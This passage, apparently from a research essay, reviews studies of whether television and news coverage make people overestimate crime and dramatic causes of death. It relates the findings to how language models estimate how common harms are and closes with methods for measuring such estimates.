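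These results are compatible. Training keeps a model's token probabilities close to what writers tend to write, but the model can also store information about what is likely in the world. It may use that information when answering a question about the world but not when continuing an ordinary sentence.

### Why colours may be a poor guide to crime

Copying describes small models and sentence probabilities fairly well, but it fails for large models asked directly about typical colours. The experiments don't settle whether context or correction explains the improvement. The work of Lepori and colleagues suggests that models have some of the information that correction would need. But context seems the better explanation for now, because it fits the effects of wording on the colour test better and requires fewer assumptions. If it is right, large models should estimate how common a harm is more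 accurately when its rate is widely published.

Models may not do as well on crime as on colours, because the colour test only required them to choose the most typical of eleven colours. A model can rank things correctly and still be far off on the amounts. In the newspaper figures, each homicide produced about 445 times as many articles as each death from heart disease. If a model corrected for only a factor of 50, it would correctly rank heart disease above homicide, but by about 3 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. Its estimate of homicide relative to heart disease would still be nine times too high.

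Colours are also unusually easy to learn from scattered mentions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that black shoes are about the same colour as a black horse, so what a model learns from one phrase carries over to another. Murder rates don't carry over between countries in that way. They studied models that handle both images and text, focusing on things people tend to leave out of captions, such as how many objects there are or what isn't in the picture. Across 32 versions of one type of model, increasing model size and training data didn't improve answers to questions about position or time, and improved those about negation very little. Counting improved slowly. Adding training examples that involved counting helped more than adding the same number of ordinary ones. By analogy, a larger model may learn to correct for the heavy coverage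 of murders, but it is unlikely to learn about assaults that nobody records.

People's judgement is a reasonable standard of truth for the colour of something like a banana, since anyone can look at one. Few people have seen enough crime to judge its rate, so a model that matched public opinion about crime could be repeating a mistake. However, governments publish crime figures that a model's estimates can be checked against, and there are no comparable figures for colour. Post-training further complicates the comparison between colour and crime, since developers have more reason to adjust answers about violence than answers about fruit.

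## Surveys of television viewers and the dispute over what they show

Researchers have argued for fifty years over whether television makes people overestimate how common crime is. By 2015 they had published more than 600 studies related to cultivation, according to Abdallah and Jöckel's *Cultivation and the dual process of dangerous and competitive worldviews* (2022). The early dispute was about surveys, and much of it concerned the fact that people who watch a lot of television differ from other people in many ways besides their viewing. This kind of problem also affects comparisons between models.

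### Heavy viewers, light viewers and the "television answer"

George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out the survey method in *Living with Television* (1976). Researchers compared heavy viewers with light ones because almost every American watched television by then. This made it hard to use the normal medical method of comparing people exposed to something with people who had never been exposed. Anyone who had grown up without television was by definition "abnormal", as The Wilson Quarterly (1981) put it. Gerbner's group distrusted laboratory experiments because watching a programme there has little in common with years of watching at home.

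The researchers based their survey questions on their counts of television content. Where television drama and official statistics disagreed, they wrote a question with two answers, one closer to the statistics and the other, which they called the "television answer", closer to television. They then subtracted the percentage of light viewers who gave the television answer from the percentage of heavy viewers who gave it, and called the difference the cultivation differential.

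In a 1979 national survey, Gerbner and colleagues asked people whether their chances of being involved in violence in any given week were about one in a hundred or about one in ten, the answer closer to what television shows. They reported in 1980 that 84% of people with low incomes chose one in ten, whether they watched a little television or a lot. Among people with higher incomes, 62% of light viewers chose it, and heavy viewers chose it almost as often as the low-income group did. Heavy viewing therefore went with a higher estimate only among people with higher incomes, and most light viewers in both groups chose one in ten.

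The answer options make these percentages hard to interpret. Gerbner and colleagues took one in a hundred as the realistic answer because there were 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people. But that is a yearly rate, and the question was about a week. Dividing by 52 gives about one crime per 16,000 people a week. Even the much higher rate from the 1974 victim survey, 3.3 per 100, gives about one in 1,600. The "realistic" answer was therefore between 16 and 160 times too high if violence means violent crime, and nobody knows the right answer if it also includes scuffles and slaps.

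A question with two options also can't show how much anyone overestimates. Someone who believes the figure is 5 in 100 will choose one in a hundred as the nearer option, while someone who believes it is 6 in 100 will choose one in ten, the same answer as someone who believes it is 60 in 100. The report also gives two wordings of the question, one about the respondent's own chances and one about how many people in 100 are involved in violence across the country, and people may well answer them differently.

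### Neighbourhood, income and schooling

Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald raised the best-known early objection in 1979. They surveyed people in Toronto and found that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once they accounted for neighbourhood crime levels, as Jamieson and Romer (2014) recount in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*.

Where people live can create a gap in fear between heavy and light viewers even if television has no effect on anyone, a problem statisticians call confounding. In an invented city, 500 people live in a safe district, 100 of them heavy viewers, and 500 live in a dangerous district, 400 of them heavy viewers. In the safe district 20% of people are afraid to go out at night, compared with 60% in the dangerous one, regardless of how much they watch. Across the city, 260 of the 500 heavy viewers (52%) are afraid, compared with 140 of the 500 light viewers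 (28%). The cultivation differential is 24 percentage points, all of it due to where people live.

Surroundings seem to affect people's sense of danger. In *Revisiting Broken Windows Theory*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025) matched areas with similar populations and found that abandoned buildings were associated with more violent crime and, in Chicago, with more residents who thought their neighbourhood was violent. People who live in such places and stay in to watch television may have good reason to be afraid.

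Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch made a broader version of the objection in 1980 and 1981. They reanalysed surveys that Gerbner's group had used, mainly the General Social Survey, a national US survey run by the National Opinion Research Center. Gerbner's group had usually controlled for background characteristics one at a time, comparing heavy and light viewers of similar education, then of similar income, and so on. When Hughes and Hirsch controlled for several at once, the differences between heavy and light viewers disappeared.

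Several controls applied together can remove a difference that remains when each is applied separately. For example, suppose another invented population has four groups of 100 people, and television again has no effect.

| Group | Heavy viewers | People who mistrust others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling, higher income | 20 | 20 |
| More schooling, lower income | 50 | 40 |
| Less schooling, higher income | 50 | 40 |
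| Less schooling, lower income | 80 | 60 |

Within each group, heavy and light viewers are equally mistrustful. Across the whole population, though, 46% of heavy viewers are mistrustful, compared with 34% of light viewers, a gap of 12 points. Comparing only people with the same schooling leaves a gap of about 7 points, because poorer people at each level of schooling still watch more and trust less. Comparing only people with the same income also leaves about 7 points. A researcher who controlled for schooling and income separately would conclude that neither explained the gap, but controlling for both at once removes it entirely.

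In the group's own figures, applying all the controls at once sometimes removed the association and sometimes only reduced it. Gerbner and colleagues combined five questions on crime and violence from the 1979 survey into an index, which had a correlation of 0.16 with viewing. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. No single control lowered the figure below 0.13, but all seven together lowered it to 0.10. For a set of questions on alienation, such as whether life is getting worse for the average person, they accepted that the overall association seemed to vanish under all the controls together.

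Doob and Macdonald's objection still applies to the remaining 0.10, because the seven controls included how close people lived to a big city but not how much crime there was in their neighbourhood. The index also combined loosely related questions. Its internal consistency, a measure of how far people's answers to the different questions go together, was 0.34, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. Knowing whether a person believes crime is rising evidently does little to predict whether that person feels safe walking at night.

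If television makes people fearful, those who never watch should be the least fearful and those who watch all day the most. Hirsch also found that non-viewers were more fearful and alienated than light viewers, and that the most extreme viewers were less so than ordinary heavy viewers. Gerbner's three categories of light, medium and heavy viewers could hide such a pattern. In a hypothetical sample, 50% of 50 non-viewers, 35% of 450 light viewers, 45% of 450 heavy viewers and 35% of 50 extreme viewers are mistrustful. Merging non-viewers with light viewers, and extreme viewers with heavy ones, gives 36.5% and 44%. Mistrust then seems to rise steadily with viewing, even though non-viewers are the most mistrustful group. But non-viewers were few and probably unusual in other ways, so I consider their answers a puzzle for the theory rather than a refutation.

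Fear could also lead to viewing, since anxious people may stay at home and watch more television. Gerbner's group had some evidence on this from a school in New Jersey, where they questioned the same students in successive years. Students who watched more television in the second year gave more fearful and mistrustful answers in the third, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier answers, their IQ and their families' social position. This is better evidence than a single survey can provide, but Gerbner and colleagues noted that attitudes also seemed to influence later viewing, and the data came from 349 students at one school.

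### Mainstreaming and resonance

In 1980, Gerbner's group responded to the critics with two new ideas, in the technical report and in *Mainstreaming of America*, an article by Gerbner, Gross and colleagues. Both rest on the possibility that television affects some groups differently from others, so that an average over everyone can hide its effects.

Mainstreaming means that heavy viewing narrows the differences between groups. The chapter in Bryant and Zillmann's collection illustrates this with figures from the General Social Surveys of 1980, 1983 and 1986. The figures are the percentages of people who gave mistrustful answers to at least two of three questions about whether other people are fair, helpful and trustworthy.

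| | Light viewers (%) | Heavy viewers (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college education | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| Some college education | 28 | 43 | +15 |

Light viewers with and without a college education were 25 points apart, while heavy viewers were 10 points apart. The group interpreted this to mean that people without a college education already held the outlook that television encourages, and that heavy viewing brought more educated people closer to it. These are raw percentages, though, so differences in income or neighbourhood among people who went to college may explain some of the 15-point difference between the two gaps.

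The alienation questions in the 1977 survey offer a stricter test, because Gerbner's group reported the results with all the controls applied at once. The correlation with viewing was −0.03 among people who hadn't finished high school, 0.01 among those who had, and 0.14 among those with some college education. The average, weighted by the number of people at each education level, is about 0.02. So Hughes could be right that there was no overall association, and Gerbner's group could also be right that there was one among people with some college education.

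That 0.14 is uncertain, however, because it rests on about 240 people, which puts the plausible range at roughly 0.01 to 0.27. The group also examined viewers by age, sex, race, income, education, newspaper reading and place of residence. With twenty such subgroups, a researcher should expect about one to pass the usual test of significance by luck. An association that appears in a subgroup after the overall one has disappeared is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher predicted that subgroup in advance.

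Gerbner and colleagues argued that mainstreaming can also move people away from the television answer. Non-white respondents were more mistrustful than white respondents on average, but non-white heavy viewers were slightly less mistrustful than non-white light viewers, with a correlation of −0.10 between viewing and mistrust. They counted this as support for the theory because it brought white and non-white respondents closer together.

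Resonance means that television has more influence on people whose own lives resemble what it shows. The group used this idea to reinterpret the Toronto study, in which Doob and Macdonald had found that viewing and fear were still correlated in high-crime parts of the city. The group argued that this showed an interaction between television and neighbourhood, because if neighbourhood alone explained the correlation, there should be none among people from the same kind of neighbourhood. The logic is correct. In my first invented example, heavy and light viewers in the dangerous district were equally afraid. If the heavy viewers there had been more afraid, district could not have fully explained the correlation, though income or age might still have explained part of it.

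Gerbner and colleagues tried to reproduce the Toronto pattern in their 1979 survey. They had no crime figures for respondents' neighbourhoods, so they assumed that poorer city dwellers lived in high-crime areas and richer ones in low-crime areas. The table gives the correlations between viewing and the five-question index with all the controls applied.

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
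| City residents | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Everyone else | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The top row matches what resonance predicts, and it is the one the group discussed. The bottom row is hard to reconcile with resonance. Well-off people outside the cities presumably lived in the safest places, yet the association was almost as strong among them as among poor city dwellers.

Another of their examples concerned the false belief that elderly people are more likely than any other age group to be victims of violent crime. About three-quarters of people in every age group held this belief. Among people over 55, heavy viewers were 13 points more likely than light viewers to hold it. Among the middle-aged they were 4 points more likely, and among those under 30 they were 3 points less likely. The difference is striking, and it is plausible that older people pay special attention to stories about older victims.

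### Do the two ideas make the theory impossible to refute?

Critics can reasonably complain that the theory now fits almost any result. If heavy viewers give the television answer more often, that is ordinary cultivation, or it can be resonance if the difference is especially large. If there is no difference, the group may already have been in the mainstream. If heavy viewers give the answer less often, that can be mainstreaming from above, where a group that started above the mainstream moves down toward it. Among non-white people under 30, for example, heavy viewers were 20 points less likely to believe that the elderly are the main victims of violence. Mainstreaming could explain this, since 89% of the group held the belief overall.

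Researchers can even use the two ideas to give opposite accounts of similar people in the same survey. On the question about one's chances of meeting violence, low-income respondents showed no effect of viewing, and Gerbner and colleagues said that better-off heavy viewers were joining them in the mainstream. On the index, which included that same question, low-income city dwellers showed the strongest effect, and the group called this resonance. The theory did not predict which would happen. Low-income respondents may also have shown no effect on the first question simply because 84% of light viewers already gave the television answer, which left heavy viewers little room to exceed them. The group acknowledged this possibility but preferred its own interpretation.

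The charge goes too far if it means that no result could count against mainstreaming. Mainstreaming predicts that heavy viewers from different groups will be closer together in their answers than light viewers from the same groups. It would be evidence against mainstreaming if heavy-viewing graduates and non-graduates were further apart than light-viewing ones. But resonance predicts this divergence when one group has more direct experience of violence than the other. To make the pair testable, a researcher would have to specify, before seeing the data, where the mainstream lies and which groups television should resonate with. The resonance analysis came close to this by using a pattern from Toronto to predict one in the United States, but only half of the table fits the prediction.

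### A correlation of about 0.1

A 1997 meta-analysis by Michael Morgan and James Shanahan, who both worked with Gerbner, combined the cultivation studies published since 1976 and found an average correlation of 0.091, according to Jamieson and Romer. By 2002 Gerbner's group put the typical figure at about 0.10.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other. For 0.091 this is about 0.8%, so more than 99% of the variation in people's answers is not associated with how much television they watch. The same correlation looks larger when expressed as a difference between groups. If half of a population are heavy viewers and half hold some fearful belief, a correlation of 0.091 means that about 54.5% of heavy viewers hold the belief, compared with 45.5% of light viewers. This gap of 9 percentage points is within the range of 5 to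 15 points that Gerbner's group considered typical.

In their 2002 chapter, Gerbner and colleagues argued that critics were wrong to play down such small effects. They pointed out that a change of a few degrees in average temperature can bring on an ice age, and that a tiny percentage of votes decided the 2000 American presidential election. They also argued that comparing heavy with light viewers understates television's effect, because light viewers may still watch several hours a day and live among people who watch more.

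The argument about light viewers is valid but limited. If television had raised everyone's estimate of crime by the same amount, heavy and light viewers would give the same answers and the correlation would be zero. A small correlation is therefore compatible with either a large effect on the whole population or no effect, and a survey of viewers can't distinguish the two. The same problem would arise in comparing two commercial language models whose developers used much of the same web text, because similar answers from both would reveal little about how that text had affected them.

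The comparisons with climate and elections show only that small effects can matter if they are real. Nearly all the studies in the 1997 meta-analysis questioned people only once, as Jamieson and Romer point out, so a small amount of confounding could have produced some or all of the average correlation. In my invented population of four groups, television had no effect on anyone, yet the correlation between viewing and mistrust is 0.12, larger than the average in the meta-analysis. Pooling hundreds of such studies makes the average more precise but can't remove an error they share.

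Surveys in other countries help a little because the programmes differ as well as the viewers. The 2002 chapter cites work by Mallory Wober that found little sign of cultivated fear in Britain, which fits the theory because British programmes contained little violence and American imports took up only about 15% of screen time. The associations were also weak in the Netherlands, although Dutch television was quite similar to American television and imported much of it. The chapter's explanation is that Dutch heavy viewers watched about as much fiction as light viewers and spent the extra time on informational programmes. This explanation is reasonable, but it was offered after the result was known.

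Students in Australia who watched more American programmes, especially crime and adventure, were more likely to see Australia as dangerous and mean, but not the United States, where the programmes were presumably set. If the students had been learning facts about crime from television, they should have applied them to the United States first. The programmes seem instead to have affected a general sense of danger, which the students applied to the place where they lived.

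### Total viewing or particular programmes

Morgan and Shanahan, quoted by Abdallah and Jöckel, later summed up Gerbner's emphasis on total viewing as a concern with "the bucket, not the drops". On this view, a link between fear and watching crime programmes may only reflect fearful people's choice of such programmes.

Several surveys have nevertheless found that the type of programme predicts fear better than total viewing does. Jamieson and Romer describe a survey of Florida adults in which those who watched television news or listened to radio news were more afraid of crime. In 2003, Romer and other colleagues also linked fear to local and national television news, but not to total viewing. Kenneth Dowler analysed a national survey from 1995 and found a weak relationship between fear and watching crime shows, but none between fear and weekly hours of television.

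Different programmes may encourage different beliefs. Abdallah and Jöckel cite a study of German and Austrian viewers by Markus Appel. People who watched more fiction were more likely to believe that the world is just, perhaps because the good characters usually win. People who watched more "infotainment", a mixture of real crime and celebrity gossip, were more likely to see the world as mean. Appel noted that someone can believe both, but the result is still a reason not to treat every murder in a text or a film as the same kind of evidence. A detective story in which the killer is caught may leave a different impression from a news report in which nobody is caught.

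For language models, the equivalent question is whether the total amount of violence in a corpus matters or only the amount in certain kinds of text, such as news. The surveys suggest that watching news matters more than total viewing, at least for fear. They can't show whether news makes people fearful or fearful people watch more news.

### Recent surveys of crime news and minority shares

Americans still think that crime is worse than official figures show. Cui and colleagues cite surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Republicans perceived substantially more violent crime than Democrats did, though supporters of both parties overestimated it. They also cite a 2024 survey by Kirsten Eddy and colleagues in which people who followed local crime news more closely thought they were more likely to become victims, and were more likely to want crime at the top of the political agenda. Party allegiance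 is a possible confounder, because it may affect both which news people choose and what they tell an interviewer about crime.

A survey on a different subject separates personal experience from media exposure. In *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) asked 866 Americans to estimate the share of people of colour in their neighbourhood, city, state and country. They counted an answer as an overestimate if it was more than 1.1 times the census figure. More than half of the respondents overestimated the share in their state and in the country, and roughly 40% to 50% overestimated it in their neighbourhood and city.

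White respondents who had people of colour among their friends, relatives and colleagues were more likely to overestimate locally, but having these contacts made almost no difference to their national estimates. How often they thought the news covered people of colour was a better predictor of those. This fits the idea that people judge nearby places from experience and distant ones from the media. A language model has no local experience to draw on, so if the comparison holds, all its estimates resemble the national ones.

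However, people who often followed the news were less likely to overestimate, while frequent users of social media were more likely to. Like a training corpus, news may both distort the picture through what it includes and supply the statistics that correct it. People who follow the news may also be better informed to begin with.

The study's statistics make its evidence look stronger than it is. Eminente and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of each group's answers, calculated the share of overestimates in each, and tested whether the two sets of 1,000 shares differed. With so many resamples, even a trivial difference between two groups will be statistically significant, so the very small error probabilities they report depend more on the number of resamples than on the answers of the 866 respondents. They also measured news coverage by respondents' own impressions, and someone who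 believes that minorities are numerous may notice or remember more stories about them.

People also overestimate small shares that have nothing to do with harm. Eminente and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which Americans put the black share of the population at 41%, when it was 12%, and the Asian share at 29%, when it was 6%. These estimates were more than three times and nearly five times the true figures. If people overestimate small shares of all kinds, that could explain why most of Gerbner's light viewers chose one in ten for violence. It couldn't explain why heavy viewers chose it more often than light ones, since both groups would make the same error. But the five crime questions in the 1979 survey were not matched with questions about equally rare but harmless things, so they can't show whether heavy viewers overestimated violence in particular or gave higher numbers in general.

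## Experiments and time series on how people form estimates of danger

To test whether people overestimate dramatic dangers in particular, researchers have to compare estimates for events that are about equally common. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) made this possible with a list of 41 causes of death in the United States, from botulism, which killed about two people a year, to heart disease, which killed 738,000.

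### Judged causes of death

In the first of five experiments, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, compared 106 pairs of causes of death. They said which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and how many times more. They usually chose correctly if one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but some of their errors were very large. Strokes killed nearly twice as many people as all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose stroke, and on average the students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

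In the third experiment, 74 people estimated how many Americans died of each cause in a year. As a starting point, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows some of the first group's average estimates, calculated as geometric means to limit the influence of extreme answers. The last column shows how many deaths from each cause the local newspaper reported in 184 days.

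| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 | 15 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found two biases in these answers. The primary bias was to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, with the crossover at about 800 deaths a year in this group. The secondary bias was that people gave quite different estimates for causes that were about equally common. To measure it, the researchers fitted a curve relating the estimates to the true figures, then checked how far each estimate was from the curve.

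The average estimate for tornadoes was 7.6 times too high. The curve shows that this group would have overestimated any cause that rare by a factor of about 4.2, so only the remaining factor of 1.8 was specific to tornadoes. The estimate for homicide was less than half the true figure but twice what the curve predicted. Lichtenstein and colleagues call homicide overestimated because its estimate was high relative to those for causes that are about as common, such as falls and emphysema.

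The starting figure also affected people's estimates. The group that began with electrocution gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, although both groups had received roughly correct information. But the two groups' secondary biases were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.91. The wording of a question can therefore change the overall level of people's estimates without much changing which causes they exaggerate.

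### The availability heuristic

Lichtenstein and colleagues explained the secondary bias partly by the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973. Under this heuristic, people judge how common something is by how easily they can remember or imagine examples. Murders and tornadoes come to mind easily because they are vivid and newspapers report them, but few people can picture a typical death from diabetes.

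The newspaper counts fit this explanation. Among eight measures, including people's ratings of how often they had heard about each cause, the number of deaths reported in the newspaper had the strongest correlation with the secondary bias, at 0.59 in one group and 0.56 in the other. Newspaper coverage seems to have mattered apart from how dramatic the deaths were. Lightning is about as sudden and violent as a tornado and killed slightly more people, but the newspaper reported 36 times as many tornado deaths, and people's average estimate was five times as high for tornadoes.

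These are only correlations across 40 causes of death, and the researchers pointed out another possible explanation. Students are more likely to know someone who died in a car crash than someone who died of a stroke, so personal experience could have led them to overestimate deaths from accidents and underestimate deaths from diseases of old age, even if they had never read a newspaper.

In the last experiment, the researchers told some people about the likely causes of the bias, including media publicity, and asked them to avoid it. In one version, people also saw earlier participants' answers and tried to improve on them. Those who got the explanation succeeded 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who didn't. Either people can't correct for news coverage when told to, or news coverage wasn't the main source of their errors.

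### Does the bias towards dramatic causes replicate?

Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) never tested statistically whether people judged dramatic and undramatic causes of death differently, though textbooks often cite their study as proof that people overestimate whatever makes the news. In *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024), Pachur ran that test on the original data and searched 816 articles for replications. He found two later studies that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage for these causes: a German study by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2005) and a Swiss study by Pachur and colleagues (2012).

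Pachur classified 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, based on descriptions in the original articles. As a check, he also asked 250 people to rate how dramatic each cause was. He then ranked the causes by actual frequency, estimated frequency and media coverage, and measured how far each cause moved from its true rank. In the American data, for example, homicide ranked 29th of the 41 causes, counting up from the rarest, but people's estimates placed it 34th. Diabetes ranked 33rd, but the estimates placed it 25th.

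In a ranking, errors can only move the rarest cause up and the most common cause down, so careless answers make rare causes look overestimated. If dramatic causes were rarer on average, they would look overestimated for this reason alone. Pachur therefore controlled for each cause's true rank, so that the estimated effect of drama came from comparing causes that were about equally common.

The table gives his results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if drama matters than if it doesn't. A value below 1 is evidence that drama doesn't matter.

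| Data | People giving estimates | Drama and media coverage | Drama and people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three | 204 | 2,430 | 0.14 |

The media clearly gave dramatic causes too much coverage. On average, drama raised a cause's rank in media coverage by about ten places out of 41, but raised its rank in people's estimates by only about one. The combined data were seven times more probable if drama had no effect on people's estimates than if it had one. The original American data gave moderately strong evidence of an effect, but neither later study reproduced it.

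The original effect may also be partly due to how Pachur sorted the causes. Some of the descriptions he used came from passages in which Lichtenstein and colleagues called the most overestimated causes sensational or called underestimated ones quiet killers. He classed stomach cancer as undramatic for this reason, while he classed breast and lung cancer as dramatic. Because the sorting depended partly on how people had misjudged the causes, it made the effect easier to find. However, the independent drama ratings avoid this circularity and gave a similar result for the American data, with a Bayes factor of 6.2.

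Pachur's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", is stronger than his full evidence supports. He also analysed eight datasets that had people's estimates but no measure of media coverage. Across all eleven datasets, drama moved a cause up by about two places, and the Bayes factor rose to 0.40, which is inconclusive. When he used drama ratings instead of the two categories, the plausible range for the effect was entirely above zero, but that Bayes factor was also inconclusive. People may have a small bias towards dramatic causes, but it is much smaller than the media's.

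An analysis of ranks also can't show whether the estimates are accurate. If people doubled their estimate for homicide but its rank stayed the same, Pachur's measure wouldn't change. He acknowledges this limitation but argues that the measure was sensitive enough to find a bias in the 1978 data.

All three studies also asked people about deaths among those they knew. These deaths predicted people's estimates well after accounting for true frequency (a Bayes factor of 120), while media coverage didn't (0.17). They were also a better guide to the true order than media coverage. Pachur concludes that people consider where their examples come from and discount the media, contrary to the theory of metacognitive myopia.

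### Television examples and their source

Pachur analysed average answers, which can't show whether heavy television viewers differ from light ones. The marketing scholar L. J. Shrum used the availability heuristic to explain why they might. In his account, people estimate the crime rate when someone asks, from the examples that come to mind first, rather than recalling an estimate they already had. Heavy viewers have seen more fictional crimes, so they think of examples more easily, and they usually don't consider that many of these came from television. Meltzer and Schnauber cite a finding by Shrum and O'Guinn that heavy viewers also answer such questions faster, as one would expect if examples come to them more easily.

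If heavy television viewers overlook the source of their examples, reminding them of it should bring their estimates closer to those of light viewers. Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn tested this in *The Effects of Television Consumption on Social Perceptions* (1998) by drawing some people's attention to television before they gave their estimates. In both studies, heavy viewers' beliefs were closer than light viewers' to what television shows, but the reminder reduced the difference. The researchers concluded that television is one cause of these beliefs.

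A survey can't provide this evidence. If heavy viewers gave higher estimates only because they lived in more dangerous neighbourhoods, a question about television should not change their estimates. But the question may also have led some people to guess the purpose of the study and lower their answers as a result. Meltzer and Schnauber had to allow for this in their survey, where 135 of 811 people guessed that it was about television's effect on beliefs about crime.

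This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Lichtenstein and colleagues' finding that warnings about media publicity didn't make people's estimates more accurate, because the two experiments measured different things. Shrum and colleagues measured the difference between heavy and light viewers, which can shrink without anyone's estimate becoming accurate. Lichtenstein and colleagues measured accuracy, and didn't separate people by how closely they followed the news.

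### Quick and careful answers

Shrum's account also predicts that viewing will have less influence on people who think carefully. In an experiment published in 2001, he told some students to answer "off the top of their heads" and others to be as accurate as possible. He told the second group that he would grade their answers and discuss them afterwards. According to Meltzer and Schnauber, the link between viewing and estimates was weaker, or even reversed, among the students told to be accurate.

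Meltzer and Schnauber tried to repeat this with 676 German adults. They asked what percentage of workers are police officers, what percentage of crimes involve weapons or violence, and how often doctors perform autopsies. They randomly told half of the people to give the first answer that occurred to them and the other half to take their time. This made no significant difference to the link between viewing and estimates. The instructions may have been too weak, since the careful group rated the importance of a correct answer at 4.2 on a five-point scale and the quick group rated it at 4.0.

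The link between viewing and estimates did vary with the type of interview. In telephone interviews, each extra hour of daily viewing went with an average estimate about 2 percentage points higher. The increase was about 1 point on questionnaires that people filled in themselves, and face-to-face interviews showed no significant link. This pattern fits Shrum's account if people feel hurried on the telephone. But the researchers hadn't assigned people to interview types at random, and the link varied in this way only among people with less education.

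Careful thought may have the opposite effect on values. In *Television's cultivation of material values*, Shrum, Burroughs and Rindfleisch (2005) used a survey and an experiment to study materialism. They found that television had more influence on people who thought actively about programmes while watching them. They suggest this is because people form values during viewing but estimate frequency only when asked. If so, a method that corrects people's estimates could leave their attitudes unchanged.

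### Randomly assigned viewing

Unlike these experiments, another varied how much television people watched. Researchers randomly assigned 213 students to watch violent programmes once or three times, and also varied how vivid the violence was. The number of viewings had no overall effect on the students' beliefs about crime. But among students who saw vivid violence, those who watched three times gave higher estimates of how common crime and police misconduct were.

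This experiment is the most direct evidence here that watching violent television can raise people's estimates of crime, because students were randomly assigned to watch more or less of it. But the researchers left out the group that watched nothing because it had only ten members. The effect also appeared only in combination with vividness, so it may well be a chance finding. The experiment did not support Shrum's explanation that more viewing makes examples come to mind more easily. If it did, students should have responded faster after watching more, but their response times hardly changed. The handbook chapter *Media Priming and Accessibility* still counts the experiment among the studies that support him.

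### Television violence and fear from 1972 to 2010

Because no experiment can control what people watch for decades, Jamieson and Romer studied how the amount of violence on American television changed between 1972 and 2010. Their coders watched 475 hours of popular prime-time drama and counted violent sequences, which fell from 6.5 an hour in 1972 to 1.4 in 1996 and then rose to 3.7 in 2010. To measure public opinion, they used two questions from Gallup surveys: whether there was anywhere within a mile of home where respondents would be afraid to walk alone at night, and whether there was more or less crime in their area than a year earlier.

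The researchers removed the long-term trend from each series and tested whether fear was unusually high in years when television was unusually violent. This avoids the main problem with comparing heavy and light viewers, who may also differ in income, education and neighbourhood, because these change little across a population from one year to the next. Removing the trend also reduces the risk of linking two things only because both happened to fall and then rise.

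With crime rates and perceived crime held constant, each additional violent sequence per hour of television was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the share of people who were afraid (coefficient 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.43). But television violence didn't predict the share who thought local crime had increased. The official crime rate did, and it was linked to fear only through that belief. Jamieson and Romer suggest that drama absorbs viewers in its world and makes them feel its dangers without changing what they believe about their own area.

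The evidence for the link with fear is weaker than the confidence interval suggests. Fear data covered only 25 years, and the simple correlation between television violence and fear was 0.22 after removing the trends, which isn't statistically significant. The link became clear only when the analysis held the other variables constant. Jamieson and Romer report a probability below 0.001 of getting such a result by chance, but a conventional test based on their published correlations gives roughly 0.05. They also had no measure of how much crime appeared in television news.

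The finding about perceived crime can't show whether television makes people overestimate how common crime is, because someone can believe that crime is ten times as common as it is and still correctly tell Gallup that it fell last year. Removing the long-term trends could also hide the effect Gerbner described, since he expected television to change beliefs gradually over years.

### Why the results differ

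Shrum's experiments suggest that television affects estimates of frequency. Jamieson and Romer found an effect on fear but not on perceived crime, and Pachur found little sign that people's estimates follow the media. These findings differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Pachur averaged everyone's answers for each cause of death, so a bias confined to heavy viewers would have been hard to see. Shrum compared heavy viewers with light ones, so he could not have detected a bias shared by both groups.

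The studies also asked about different subjects. Most adults know people who have died of cancer or heart disease, but few know a murder victim or have seen how many police officers a country employs. People may rely on television only where they lack personal experience, much as the survey by Eminente and colleagues suggested for minority shares. This would reconcile Pachur's results with Shrum's, but testing it would require asking the same people both kinds of question.

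### Matched events and separate questions

Any test for a bias towards dramatic events needs undramatic events that are just as common. Without them, the whole 7.6-fold overestimate in the average answer for tornadoes would seem to be due to the news, but more than half of it, measured as a ratio, came from how people estimate rare causes in general. Tests of language models need the same comparison, because their estimates may also shift towards the middle of the range. Measuring an overestimate specific to harm also requires harmless events, which the list of causes of death doesn't include.

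A test should also measure frequency estimates separately from attitudes. In Jamieson and Romer's data, fear rose with television violence, but beliefs about local crime did not. A single index combining the two would have hidden this difference.

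## How to measure a model's estimate of how common something is

Researchers can ask a model about the same risk in several ways and get quite different numbers. Suppose burglars break into 1% of homes in some country each year, and a researcher wants to measure a model's estimate of that rate.

### Ways to get a number

One method is to describe a single household to the model, ask whether the household was burgled last year, and read the token probabilities for "yes" and "no". If "yes" gets 3% and "no" gets 97%, the estimate is 3%. In practice, some of the probability goes to answers that start differently, such as "Probably not", and the researcher has to decide how to count them.

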